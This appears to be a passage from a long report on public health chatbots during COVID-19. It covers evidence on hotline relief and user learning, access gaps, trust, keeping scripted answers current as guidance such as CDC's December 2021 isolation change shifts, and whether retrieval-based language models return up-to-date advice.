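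Yet the median time from the first meeting with an authority to a working bot was eight weeks. Ready-made answers, which Aaron introduced in June 2021, appear to have shortened this from about 12 weeks to five. Five weeks is still a long time at the start of an epidemic, so an agency that wants early relief needs to have its chatbot ready beforehand. It also needs somebody to edit the answers, often just as calls are rising, and this work reduces the time the bot saves.

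The study had no control group, which Voelskow and colleagues attribute to the emergency. But the authorities started using CovBot at different times. If the order had been random, those still waiting could have served as a control group at little extra cost.

### Other evidence from the United States

The CDC's public SmartFind chatbots answered from frequently asked questions that the agency had already cleared. They are no longer active, according to *NCIRD SmartFind ChatBots*, an entry in the inventory of AI systems kept by the US health department (HHS). CDC staff still use a version of SmartFind to manage emails from partner organisations and keep a shared collection of answers. The entry has no figures on how many people used the public chatbots or whether enquiries fell.

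The internal version, in which software finds the approved answer and an employee checks it before replying, could still save work by reducing the time each enquiry takes. Members of the public also wouldn't have to understand a menu. But the number of enquiries would stay the same, so this would help much less in a surge.

Published evidence from routine public health work is scarce too. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records for accounts of AI that public health bodies in high-income countries had used. They excluded most work on outbreaks and found eight reports. One described Maya, a chatbot on the website of a Texas nutrition programme for women and young children. In interviews with 19 mothers in 2022, participants said Maya was a more efficient way to get information than calling a hotline, visiting a clinic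 or sending an email.

The mothers were comparing the chatbot with a telephone line they could have called, so at least some of Maya's conversations probably replaced calls. Nineteen interviews can't show how many. Questions about a nutrition programme's benefits and approved shops also change less than questions about quarantine during an epidemic.

### What users learn

A chatbot that doesn't reduce hotline calls may still be worth having if it informs people who would never have phoned. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test what users know or do afterwards. Ideally, they would also compare users with people who got the same information from a web page.

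van Baal, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Testing behaviour change with an artificial intelligence chatbot*, made a small attempt in Melbourne in October 2020, during one of the world's strictest lockdowns. They recruited 59 people, most of them in their twenties, to use a university chatbot called Cory COVID-Bot in English or Vietnamese. Before and after, participants looked at 30 reasons for leaving home, such as a walk at 5 pm in a busy park with narrow paths, and marked on a scale how certain they were that it was all right to go.

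Participants were more certain after using the chatbot. The average distance from the uncertain midpoint of the scale rose from 28.8 to 32.5. But van Baal and colleagues ignored the direction of that distance, so somebody who became more confident in a wrong answer would have counted as an improvement. Everyone in the study also used the chatbot, so it could not show whether a government web page would have had the same effect.

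A much larger trial did include that comparison, although for a different purpose. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a generative chatbot could make parents more willing to have their children vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. The 1,297 parents lived in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and their children were unvaccinated or their vaccination status was unknown.

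Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned the parents to receive no message, read official public health materials, or talk for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old when the results appeared in June 2026. One gave short, conversational replies and the other wrote in the model's usual style.

ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that every group of parents given information was more willing to vaccinate immediately afterwards than the group given none. The official materials had the largest effect. After 15 days, parents given the materials or the conversational chatbot were still more willing than the no-message group. After 45 days, only those given the materials were. No group reported more vaccinations than the no-message group at either point, though 45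 days is a short time to arrange one.

The trial showed that a generative chatbot had no advantage over text that agencies already had. Without the written materials for comparison, its early results would have looked like a success for the chatbots. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. At 45 days, one group differed reliably from the no-message group and another did not, which doesn't establish that those two groups differed reliably from each other.

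The best objection is that the trial assigned people official materials they might not have chosen to read. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Neil Sehgal, the first author, wondered whether hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on a CDC web page. If twice as many would start a conversation with a chatbot, it could inform more people overall even if it informed each person no better. The trial did not test this, because the researchers chose which source each participant used. It also measured persuasion about a familiar vaccine. People who want to know tonight's quarantine rule already have a reason to read the answer, and for them a chatbot's main advantage might be finding the right paragraph faster.

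Chatbots have done better elsewhere. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and Qu, 2025) reports a school-based trial with parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in China, where most families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) announced that the chatbot had improved uptake, and the team is adapting the system for other uses, including pandemic preparedness. The result shows that a chatbot can affect what parents do as well as what they intend. It is compatible with the finding of Sehgal and colleagues, who tested whether a chatbot was better than good written materials for parents in three other countries.

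A poor chatbot could harm the agency that runs it. Harrison and colleagues describe a test of S.A.R.A.H., WHO's generative chatbot, in which researchers gave it ten statements containing health misinformation. Some of its replies changed the subject or offered no evidence against the false claim. The researchers warned that the chatbot could erode trust in WHO. By January 2026, S.A.R.A.H. was no longer active on WHO's website.

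### People without access

Any telephone can reach a hotline, but a WhatsApp chatbot requires a smartphone, a data connection and an account with a private company. In January 2020 Malawi had about 8.6 million mobile connections, 2.8 million internet users and 510,000 social media users, according to figures that Ndemera and colleagues cite. There may have been fewer telephone users than connections, since one person can have two SIM cards. Still, most of the country's telephone users could have dialled the hotline Chipatala cha pa Foni but could not have opened the chatbot.

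The same research team later asked Malawians whether they would want the chatbot in a future epidemic. *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response* (Ngwira, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a September 2024 workshop with 18 health workers and 21 members of community organisations. About 80% said they would use the chatbot. Health workers rated its acceptability 4.9 out of 5 on average, and members of the public rated it 3.9.

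The discussions were more informative than the scores. All participants were supposed to have used the chatbot before, but some said they first heard of it at the workshop and had got their COVID-19 information from the radio. The participants were connected to community organisations, so awareness among other Malawians was probably even lower. Participants also pointed out that most villagers had no smartphone and that people from the north might struggle with both English and Chichewa. They suggested an SMS version.

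When something went wrong in English, the chatbot displayed an error message, but in Chichewa it sometimes failed without one. One participant said that after two or three attempts, users concluded that the mistake was theirs and gave up. The ministry could not have found this fault in its usage figures, because a person who leaves after a silent failure looks much like one who got what they wanted. Volunteers like those who tested Uji would probably have found it.

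Surveys can miss language gaps too. Only 8% of the callers who completed the CovBot survey wanted a language other than German, but the questionnaire was in German, so people who couldn't follow the bot were unlikely to fill it in.

The evidence about age is mixed. *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots* includes one American study in which people aged 51 to 90 were the most likely to use a chatbot, and another in which people aged 60 and over completed 13% of the symptom assessments. At Prisma Health, users over 65 were among the groups more likely to call the chat helpful. So there is little reason to assume older people dislike chatbots. But these studies only cover older people who had the equipment and found the service, so they leave out those who had neither a smartphone nor someone to help them.

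Keeping a telephone line open is the practical way to serve people who can't use a chatbot. Government Technology's *California’s Chatbot Joins Fight Against COVID-19 Misinformation* reports that the state's public health department kept a multilingual hotline for people without the internet when it launched a vaccine chatbot in English and Spanish. People who can only phone could also benefit most from call relief. If those who are comfortable online use the chatbot and the agency keeps its hotline staff, phone callers should have a shorter wait.

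### Trust in the chatbot and in the agency

People judge a chatbot partly by who runs it. In one experiment included in *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots*, users' trust in the provider affected how capable they thought the chatbot was, and this perceived ability was the main influence on how they reacted to it. In another study, hospital employees were suspicious of a screening tool that didn't clearly carry their hospital's branding. Users of the Thai government's chatbot wanted its design to represent the public health authorities more clearly.

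An official logo therefore helps only as much as people trust the agency. In the United States, the share of adults who trust the CDC's advice fell from 75% to about 50% between 2022 and 2025, according to a survey of 2,205 people described by TechTarget. Trust in state agencies fell from 80% to 66%, and in local health officials from 82% to 70%. An American chatbot might now do better under a county health department's name than under the CDC's, even with identical text.

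Participants in the provider experiment rated a chatbot more positively than a person when they thought the two were equally able. The researchers suggested that people may find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Malawians phoned in their symptoms because they wanted a human for sensitive matters, and with the 79% of surveyed CovBot callers who said that a voicebot cannot replace an employee. The most likely explanation is that the experiment's participants thought the chatbot was as able as a person, while CovBot's callers had been talking to a machine that often misunderstood them, at a time when its lines were overloaded.

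Willingness to use a chatbot is also a poor guide to actual use. In a Saudi survey from the same review, 84% of respondents said they were willing to use a COVID-19 chatbot in future, but only 40% had known such chatbots existed and 24% had used one. The researchers sent the survey through social media and messaging apps, so awareness was probably lower among people offline.

People who use an official chatbot can also tell when no one maintains it. Users of a Brazilian telehealth service's COVID-19 chatbot noticed old content, one of the shortcomings recorded in *Evaluating User Experience With a Chatbot Designed as a Public Health Response*.

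## Why do scripted answers go out of date, and how are they kept current?

A scripted answer stays the same until somebody edits it, but official advice can change several times in a few weeks. To update the chatbot, staff usually have to notice the change, rewrite every reply it affects, wait for reviewers and translators, and test the result before releasing it. Users keep getting the old answer in the meantime.

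### How often advice changes

In February 2020, CDC published guidance for health workers who might have caught COVID-19 from a patient. Employers used it to decide who could keep working and who had to isolate. *Real-Time CDC Consultation during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wozniczka, Demeke and colleagues, 2021) describes how the guidance changed. On 7 March, CDC allowed exposed workers without symptoms to keep working if their employer had run out of other ways to find staff. On 15 April, it moved the start of the risky period from when the patient's symptoms began to 48 hours earlier. On 19 May, CDC simplified the guidance, which prompted many questions about how a patient's mask affected the risk. On 23 May, it reformatted the guidance to make it clearer.

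That makes four changes in 11 weeks, the last two four days apart. A chatbot team that needed five days for an update could not have released the 19 May version before CDC replaced it. The delay might not have mattered much, since the 23 May revision was mainly about clarity. The change on 15 April was shorter but more important. A nurse who had treated a patient the day before the patient's symptoms began counted as exposed on 15 April but not on 14 April. If she had relied on an outdated answer, she might have kept working while infectious.

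Wozniczka and colleagues worked on a CDC telephone service for health professionals, which took 3,154 calls about COVID-19 between March and July 2020. One difficulty they mention is that callers were using guidance that CDC had recently replaced, though they don't say how many did. If clinicians who cared enough to phone CDC had outdated guidance, a small chatbot team could easily have it too.

### One change, from announcement to chatbot

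On 27 December 2021, the CDC cut the recommended isolation period for people with COVID-19 from 10 days to 5. Suppose a state health department had to make this change in a scripted chatbot that answered in English and several other languages.

The chatbot's staff would first have had to work out what the new rule was, because CDC's media statement of 27 December 2021 contained two versions. In the opening paragraph, the agency wrote that people could leave isolation after 5 days if they had no symptoms. In a summary box further down, it wrote that people whose symptoms were "resolving" could leave too. The chatbot's answer to someone with a fading cough on day 5 would have depended on which version the script writer had copied.

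Another copy of CDC's statement (2021) has the same date but different wording. Its opening paragraph covers people whose symptoms are resolving, provided they have had no fever for 24 hours. CDC presumably corrected the text without changing the date, so a writer who had already copied the original wording could not have told from the date that the text had changed.

The right answer also depended on the user's job. Health workers had their own guidance, and the CDC had already shortened their isolation in a statement of 23 December 2021. Only the reworded copy of the 27 December statement has a sentence excluding them from the general rule, so a writer working from the other copy could easily have given nurses the wrong advice.

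State agencies then had to pass the change on. Wisconsin's health department, DHS, promptly announced the new periods in a bulletin and added that it was "currently working to update all communication and guidance materials". Until it finished, those materials could have contradicted the bulletin, and so could any chatbot that took its answers from them.

Next, the staff had to find every reply that the change affected, most obviously the reply to "How long must I isolate?" The statement also changed the advice on quarantine, which is for people who have been near an infected person but have no confirmed infection. How long they had to stay home now depended on their vaccinations, including which vaccine they had received and how long ago. Staff also had to check replies about masks, testing, school and returning to work. Changing "10 days" to "5 days" everywhere would have left out the 5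 days of mask-wearing that came afterwards.

A clinical reviewer would then have had questions that CDC had not yet answered, such as whether the new period applied to schoolchildren and whether people needed a negative test before leaving isolation. On 4 January 2022, eight days after the announcement, CDC clarified that the period did apply to schoolchildren, according to Stobbe (2022), in *CDC posts rationale for shorter isolation, quarantine*. Anthony Fauci, the White House's top medical adviser, said on 2 January that CDC was considering a test requirement, but two days later the agency decided against it. Instead, it told people who had a test and wanted to use it to do so towards the end of the five days, according to Bonifield, Collins and Dillinger (2022), in *The CDC released updated Covid-19 isolation guidance*. A chatbot team that had acted on Fauci's remark would have had to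 reverse its edit.

CDC had to explain how to count the five days of isolation. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, its 4 January guidance recommended "at least 5 full days", starting with the first full day after symptoms began. If someone fell ill on a Monday afternoon, Tuesday was day 1 and they could leave isolation on Sunday at the earliest. A user who counted Monday as day 1 would have left on Saturday, a day early.

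The chatbot therefore needed at least two updates in eight days. If the department had sent its first script to translators on 28 December and they had taken a week, the translations would have come back on 4 January, just as CDC added to the advice. The translators would also have had to use different words for "isolation" and "quarantine", because the two rules now had different conditions.

Testing and release can add more delay. A website may show the new reply at once while a telephone service plays the old one until a new recording is ready. During that time the agency gives two answers to the same question, and people who compare them can't tell which is current.

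### The arithmetic of update delay

The number of outdated answers depends on how many people ask about the changed subject and how long each group waits for the update:

outdated answers = questions per day × update delay in days

This has to be worked out separately for each language and channel because their delays differ. Suppose a chatbot gets 3,000 questions a day about isolation, 80% of them in English and the rest in other languages. Updating the English reply takes 1 day: one hour to notice the change, five to rewrite the text, eight for clinical review, and ten for testing and release. Translation and local checks take another 3 days. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible.

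| Users | Questions per day | Update delay | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,400 | 1 day | 2,400 |
| Other languages | 600 | 4 days | 2,400 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 4,800 |

Over the four days, 25% of the answers in English and all of the answers in other languages are outdated. The fifth of users who use other languages receive half of the outdated answers. An agency that checked only its English chatbot would think it had fixed the problem after a day.

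Each hour saved on the English update prevents 100 outdated answers, compared with 25 for each hour saved on the translations. Cutting the English delay from 24 hours to 6 would therefore prevent 1,800 outdated answers, the same number as cutting the delay in other languages from 4 days to 1. Working on the English text first would probably reduce the total fastest, but it would leave people who depend on translations with old advice for days, and they may have fewer other ways to find out that it has changed. Faster drafting and clinical review help everyone, because the translators can also start sooner.

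This calculation uses a steady rate of questions, but an announcement tends to prompt a rush of them, as happened at the Israeli hotline. If twice as many people asked in English on the first day, the one-day delay would produce 4,800 outdated answers instead of 2,400. Delay in the first few hours therefore tends to produce more outdated answers than the average rate would.

Some outdated answers do more harm than others. When CDC shortened isolation, someone who got the old answer might have stayed home five days longer than necessary and lost wages. If an agency lengthens isolation, someone who gets the old answer may go back to work while still infectious. An agency short of staff should first update the answers where the advice has become stricter.

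### What chatbot teams found

A Brazilian telehealth service launched a chatbot called Ana in March 2020, with 85 question-and-answer pairs. Between November 2020 and January 2021, researchers watched 15 volunteers use Ana and then interviewed them for *Evaluating User Experience With a Chatbot Designed as a Public Health Response*. Vaccines were on their way, but Ana had no information about them. In four comments, volunteers pointed out outdated information or doubted that the answers were current. One asked how often the service updated the answers and whether there was news of a vaccine, and said this affected the chatbot's credibility.

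Four comments is a small number, but each volunteer tried only about three topics. Most had a university degree, so they may have been more likely than other users to notice a gap. In a separate survey, 63 people who had just checked their symptoms rated Ana's usefulness at 4.57 out of 5 on average. High ratings like these don't show that a chatbot's answers are current, because users who don't know the advice has changed have no reason to rate it lower. Malawi's chatbot, which was out of service for much of 2021, had an even longer gap in its vaccine information.

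Five health-care systems in Colorado offered their patients a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccination in English and Spanish. It worked by text message, and two of the systems also put it on their websites. According to AJMC's *Chatbot Systems Using AI May Feasibly Provide Access to Information* (2023), the team produced 55 versions of the text chatbot and 33 of the web chatbot between 19 April 2021 and 22 March 2022. That is a new text version about every six days and a new web version about every ten. Web users may sometimes have waited longer for new advice, or the team may have combined several changes in one web release.

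The chatbot received 3,994 questions from 2,479 users, or about 45 for each of the 88 versions. A health ministry with a million users would have to make the same edits, so updating a large chatbot takes far less work per user. Small agencies might do better to share a set of answers and adapt only the local details, as long as someone makes sure each agency receives the changes.

In *An artificially intelligent natural language processing chatbot*, Zhou, Silvasstar and colleagues (2023) measured how often the Colorado chatbot matched a message to a suitable reply. The match rate rose from 54% at the start to 91.1% at the end. The chatbot fell behind when new subjects emerged, such as the Delta variant, and improved when the team added content about them. A chatbot can therefore become outdated when the public's questions change, even if all its replies are still correct. The match rate doesn't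 show whether the replies were current.

Siedlikowski and colleagues tried to use software to reduce the work of updating Chloe, the Canadian company chatbot. They built a web scraper, a program that automatically copies information from chosen web pages. It checked official sources every hour at the peak of the first wave, and every four hours once the news had slowed. If changes appear at random times, hourly checks find them after 30 minutes on average and four-hourly checks after two hours. Either is much faster than waiting for an employee to notice, but it only shortens the first stage of the update. The team still counted keeping up with guidelines that changed often and differed between provinces among its main challenges, and had to monitor the information constantly.

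The review *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots* reports that staff behind the Thai government chatbot "COVID-19 Preventable" also described daily updates as a constant challenge. They had to turn complicated material into short replies every day, and they needed new ways to organise the content as the number of users and questions grew. The chatbot supported a hotline run by the risk communication unit of the country's emergency operations centre (Rodsawang, Thongkliang and colleagues, 2020, *Designing a Competent Chatbot to Counter the COVID-19 Pandemic*). The unit's staff found the work hard even though they were part of the organisation managing the emergency, an advantage an outside contractor would not have.

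None of these teams published the update delay itself. An agency could easily measure it by recording when each piece of advice took effect and when each language version of the chatbot began to give it. Without those two times, it's impossible to say whether 55 versions in 11 months was enough.

### Preparing for the next change

Published guidance on how to update a health chatbot is hard to find. HITAP's *Thinking of Creating a Chatbot in Public Health?* (2023), a planning guide from a Thai research body, has ten headings for what to consider beforehand, including the team and the content, but none specifically for updating. The experience of chatbot teams supports some of the steps below, and the others rest on reasoning. No study seems to have compared chatbots that followed a particular step with chatbots that didn't.

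Each answer should have a named employee who must check it when the advice changes, and a deputy to cover holidays. Otherwise everyone may assume that somebody else is watching. CDC made its isolation announcement two days after Christmas, when the employee responsible might well have been away. This recommendation rests mostly on reasoning, although a vaccine chatbot for Indian health workers used a similar arrangement. *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot* describes an expert who was responsible for checking the chatbot's content and language before they went to the developer.

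The agency should also keep one source text for each answer and produce every channel and language version from it. This prevents the website, text service and telephone line from diverging as different people edit them. The Indian team started with questions and answers approved by the health ministry and kept them in a single master sheet, initially in English. In Europe, Rambaud and colleagues found that the scattered translation of HealthBuddy+ made updates hard to time and track.

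Software can store the number of isolation days separately and insert it into every translation, so that a change from 10 to 5 appears in all languages at once. This works if only the number changes, but in December 2021 the conditions for leaving isolation changed too. Grammar can also cause trouble. Russian, for example, uses a different form of the word "days" after 2 than after 5.

Another shortcut is to translate each reply automatically when a user asks for it. *Development and testing of a multi-lingual Natural Language Processing-based deep learning system* describes a chatbot called DR-COVID, which stored its answers in English and translated them with Google's software. This removes the three-day wait in the example above. But nobody checks the translation before the user reads it, and a mistranslated medical instruction that sounds certain could be worse than an old answer. An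 agency might use automatic translation for languages in which bilingual staff have tested the software on health texts, and keep human translators for the rest.

Every answer also needs an effective date and an expiry date. The effective date stops the chatbot from announcing a rule before it applies, which could happen if staff prepare the text in advance. The expiry date flags advice that nobody has looked at. It might be a week away for an isolation rule during a new outbreak and six months away for advice on washing hands. On that date, the software should alert the answer's owner. Deleting the answer automatically would be risky, because a message telling people with breathing trouble to call an ambulance should not disappear when an employee misses a deadline. The case for these dates rests on reasoning, though CDC did reword a statement without changing its date, which shows that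 software that only watches for new dates can miss a change.

### How much review is worth the wait?

Guidance posted without enough review may have to be withdrawn. On Friday 18 September 2020, CDC posted new text about how the coronavirus spreads, naming small airborne particles as a common route. By Monday it had taken the text down. "Unfortunately an early draft of a revision went up without any technical review," CDC's Jay Butler said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). A spokesman quoted in WRAL's *Advice on virus transmission vanishes from CDC website* said the agency was tightening its criteria for reviewing guidance before posting it.

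A scraper like Chloe's would have made this worse if it had been feeding that page directly to a chatbot. It would have copied the draft within an hour and reversed the change on Monday, giving users three sets of advice in four days. The safety of fast copying depends on how the original page is checked and published.

Review makes advice more consistent, but it can also keep poor advice in force for longer. Scientists had been urging CDC for months to acknowledge airborne spread, according to Axios' *CDC says it mistakenly published guidance about COVID-19 spreading through air* (2020). The unreviewed draft was closer to their view than the text that replaced it.

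A simple calculation helps decide how long a second reviewer should have. Let *p* be the share of edits that contain an error, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *T* the number of hours an uncaught error would stay up. If questions arrive steadily and a wrong answer does as much harm as an outdated one, the review is worth a wait of up to *p* × *c* × *T* hours.

Suppose 5% of edits contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of them. CDC's draft stayed up for about three days, so let *T* be 72 hours. The longest worthwhile wait is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 72 = 2.9 hours. If a wrong answer would do ten times as much harm as an outdated one, as it might if it gave the dose of a medicine, the limit rises to about 29 hours. The percentages are guesses, but the calculation shows that the agency should not send every edit through the same review. Long reviews are also less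 necessary when staff find errors sooner. If they would notice a mistake within six hours instead of 72, the reviewer in the first example should take no more than about 15 minutes.

In a fast approval route, the owner could draft the change and an on-call reviewer with clinical knowledge could compare it with the official text within two hours. A full committee would review it later. The second check prevents one employee's mistake from reaching every user, and the time limit prevents the request from waiting in someone's inbox. An agency also has to restrict who can approve edits, or an intruder could easily use the fast route to change answers. CDC's mistaken posting is direct evidence for the second check, but the two-hour limit is based only on the calculation above.

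### Releasing the new answer

An agency can ease the conflict between speed and review by withdrawing an old answer before the new one is ready. The chatbot then tells people that the advice has changed and gives them the hotline number and a link to the official announcement. Staff can review the replacement without leaving up advice that the agency knows is wrong.

In the example above, suppose the agency withdraws the old translations on day 1, when the new English text goes live. Outdated answers in other languages fall from 2,400 to 600. The other 1,800 users get a notice instead of an answer, and some will phone the hotline. This is worthwhile if the old advice is dangerous. If the rule has become slightly more lenient, it may be better to leave the old answer up with a warning that newer advice exists. The notice also needs translating, but staff can do this months in advance because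 it doesn't describe the change.

CDC removed the children's branch from its symptom checker in 2020, which shows that withdrawing scripted answers is practical. But the three-month gap was much too long, and nobody measured whether the parents the tool sent to the CDC website found what they needed there.

Before releasing a changed answer, staff should retest all the answers related to it. Otherwise the chatbot might tell a father to isolate for 5 days and then, when he asks about his daughter, tell him that the family must wait 10. A list of related answers makes these conflicts easier to find. Staff should also run a set of earlier users' questions through the chatbot, because a new intent, or question category, can attract messages that used to go to an existing one. For example, after someone adds an intent for booster doses, the software may start sending questions about second doses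 there.

Retesting has better support than most of the other steps. CDC's symptom checker wrongly gave mild advice to people struggling to breathe at a time when the agency was repeatedly changing it. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Equity and Access*, Perez-Ramos, Leon-Thomas and colleagues (2023) tested seven versions of Ana, a chatbot in New York State, before its launch. Most of their revisions fixed faults such as broken links or made the language easier to understand. Siedlikowski's team had about 10 colleagues try Chloe after each major update. A group that small can find faults such as a broken button but can't check every combination of province, symptoms and travel history, so a decision tree also needs automatic tests.

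### After the release

A "last reviewed" date under each reply lets users judge how far to trust it. It would also have answered the Brazilian volunteer who asked how often the service updated its answers. That question is modest evidence that people want such a date, but there is little evidence on whether they act on it. The date should change only when a person has checked the reply against current advice. If the software updates the date every night, old answers will look recently reviewed.

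A date alone can also be too vague, as with the two versions of CDC's statement of 27 December. Adding the time or a version number would solve this. It would also help hotline staff work out which reply a caller had read, provided the agency keeps old versions in a proper archive. Cambodia's health ministry used the messaging app Telegram to coordinate with other agencies during the pandemic, which was quick but made official messages hard to find later.

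Staff should read the log of unanswered questions every day during an emergency so that the chatbot doesn't fall behind when people begin to ask about something new, as happened with Delta in Colorado. The Thai team used these questions to decide what to add next. Rambaud and colleagues gave country staff anonymised lists of users' questions, and their Bulgarian colleagues also used the lists to prepare television interviews and webinars.

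Questions can improve the official advice itself. Wozniczka and colleagues describe how CDC learned from calls that its guidance gave different fever thresholds for different groups without explaining why, and then made them consistent. CDC also learned from calls that some recovered patients were isolating for months because they kept testing positive. This prompted it to investigate, and in July 2020 it stopped recommending repeated negative tests as the main way to end isolation. Logging questions is therefore the best-supported step in the process.

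However, a log of unanswered questions contains only messages that the chatbot couldn't match. If someone asks how long to isolate and receives last month's rule, the software counts the question as answered. Staff also need to read a sample of answered questions, especially on subjects where the guidance has recently changed.

People who asked before the change may still be following the old answer. A correction notice tells them what has changed: "On 20 December we told you to isolate for 10 days. The advice is now 5 days, followed by 5 days in a mask." Because the old isolation period was 10 days, only people who asked in the previous 10 days are likely to need the notice. At 3,000 questions a day, that is up to 30,000 notices.

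Sending that many messages can burden users, who might stop reading before an important change. *Design and implementation of a health messaging protocol* describes AZCOVIDTXT, an Arizona text-message service whose team considered three to five messages a week ideal, to avoid burdening subscribers. People chose whether to receive its informational messages. An agency that sent a notice for every small edit could quickly exceed that number, so it should probably save notices for changes that affect what someone ought to do now.

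Notices also require contact details, which many chatbots don't collect. WHO had no way to alert earlier users of Health Alert in August 2020. Siedlikowski and colleagues stored names and telephone numbers only for people who signed up for Chloe's daily health check, and let everyone else stay anonymous. An agency could offer the same choice by asking users who receive an answer that is likely to change whether they want a message if it does. For anonymous users, the best substitute is to start the next conversation with a short list of recent changes. The case for correction notices rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence, since the Arizona service shows only that an agency can send regular messages to people who agree to them.

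### Planned retirement

An unmaintained chatbot is more dangerous than a closed one because it still looks official. All its answers will eventually be wrong or irrelevant, and there may be nobody left to read the complaints. An owner who ends regular updates, as Chloe's developers did, also has to switch off the old answers. Australia's government launched a COVID-19 chatbot on WhatsApp in early 2020 and decommissioned it in 2022.

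An agency should decide at launch what will trigger the chatbot's closure, such as the end of the declared emergency or a month with very few questions, and set aside money to keep the answers current until then. At closure, it can replace the menu with a final message saying that the service has ended and where to find current advice. This message should stay up for months, because people save telephone numbers and old posters remain on walls. Staff also need to remove links from other organisations' websites, which could take a while for a chatbot like HealthBuddy+ that many national sites had embedded.

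Some functions need a replacement before the chatbot closes. Australia's chatbot also let people register that they were isolating, and anyone still using a service like that would need another way to register. These steps are based on reasoning, and there is little published evidence about what happens to users when a health chatbot shuts down.

The agency should keep the parts of the chatbot it could reuse. In the University of Georgia's *Chatbots deployed in response to COVID-19 pandemic*, Elena Karahanna, who studied pandemic chatbots, says developers built many of them very quickly and suggests preparing modules that different organisations can adapt next time. Such a module could include the menus, test questions and translated notices. The old health advice should stay in an archive so that nobody mistakes it for a current answer.

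## Do AI systems that search official pages give current answers?

AI systems that search official pages usually give current answers if the search returns the current page without an older version. A generative chatbot can use new advice as soon as its copy of the official page is updated, and one page can supply the answers in every language. But searches sometimes return old pages, models can mix old rules with new ones, and some assistants often answer without searching.

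### Why a model's memory favours old advice

If a thousand pages in a language model's training text give the isolation period as 10 days and fifty give it as 5, the model will probably write "10". Old advice has had longer to spread into news stories, school letters and other websites, so it often appears on more pages than the advice that replaced it.

If the advice changed after a model's training cutoff, the training text doesn't contain the new version. *What is the impact of artificial intelligence-based chatbots on infodemic management?* (Morita, Lotto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ChatGPT model whose training text ended in September 2021. If someone had asked it in April 2023 about a bivalent booster, a COVID-19 vaccine against two forms of the virus, it would have replied that it had no information about any boosters.

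*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) counted mentions of systematic reviews in the training text of OLMo 2, one of the few models whose developers publish that text. Systematic reviews are studies that pool the evidence on one medical question. Older reviews appeared more often than recent ones.

They then asked eight models 512 questions on which the reviewers had changed their conclusion. The models gave the outdated conclusion 32% to 41% of the time. Each question had only three possible answers, so even random guessing would give the outdated one a third of the time.

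*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Each of its 721 questions about clinical guidelines offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two that matched neither version, and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time, and one of the other two 3% of the time, so its wrong recommendations were usually outdated ones.

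Accuracy also fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. A model whose training text ends in June may therefore still give advice that an agency replaced in March. Developers can give each new model a later cutoff, but during an outbreak the advice may have changed on the same day that someone asks for it.

### How retrieval works

A retrieval system first splits the official pages into passages short enough to search and compare. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) split 687 UK government documents on public health at their headings into 5,358 passages, and kept with each passage the headings above it. Without those headings, a sentence like "stay at home for 5 days" may not show whether it applies to the public or to nurses.

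Passages that are too short can separate a rule from its exceptions, while passages that are too long mix several subjects. In the British documents, the right passage ranked noticeably lower once it was longer than about 700 to 800 words, although it usually stayed in the top ten.

The system then searches for passages relevant to the user's question, often in two ways. One is a keyword search, which looks for words that the question and a passage share and gives more weight to rare words. It works well for the name of a medicine, but could miss a passage about "isolation" when the user asks about "staying home".

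A meaning-based search can find that passage. A program called an embedding model turns the question and each passage into separate long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search ranks the passages by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely each passage's list points in the same direction as the question's list.

The system now has two rankings and needs to merge them. Feldman and colleagues used a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage this score:

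score = *α* / (60 + meaning rank) + (1 − *α*) / (60 + keyword rank)

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the meaning-based search counts. The 60 keeps first place from dominating. With it, a passage in first place gets less than 2% more points than one in second place, instead of twice as many.

Suppose someone asks how long to isolate, and the collection contains both the current rule of 5 days and the old rule of 10 days. With *α* = 0.75, which was the best value for several of the embedding models in the British study, the scores might be:

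| Passage | Meaning rank | Keyword rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule, 5 days | 2 | 1 | 0.75/62 + 0.25/61 = 0.01620 |
| Old rule, 10 days | 1 | 6 | 0.75/61 + 0.25/66 = 0.01608 |

The current rule's score is less than 1% higher than the old rule's. If the current rule had ranked third in the keyword search instead of first, its score would have been 0.01607 and the old rule would have scored higher. The formula doesn't use a passage's date, so the current rule scored higher only because its wording happened to suit the question.

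Finally, the language model writes its answer from the top few passages. In this example, it would probably receive both rules and have to work out which one applies.

### The British test

Feldman and colleagues tested retrieval with PubHealthBench, 7,929 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the 5,358 passages. The best embedding model ranked the right passage first for 76% of the questions and in the top ten for 98%. Adding keyword search raised these figures to 80% and 99%. It helped weaker embedding models much more, and one of them ranked the right passage first for 63% of the questions, up from 27%. A health agency with a small budget could therefore get good results from a cheap embedding model by adding keyword search.

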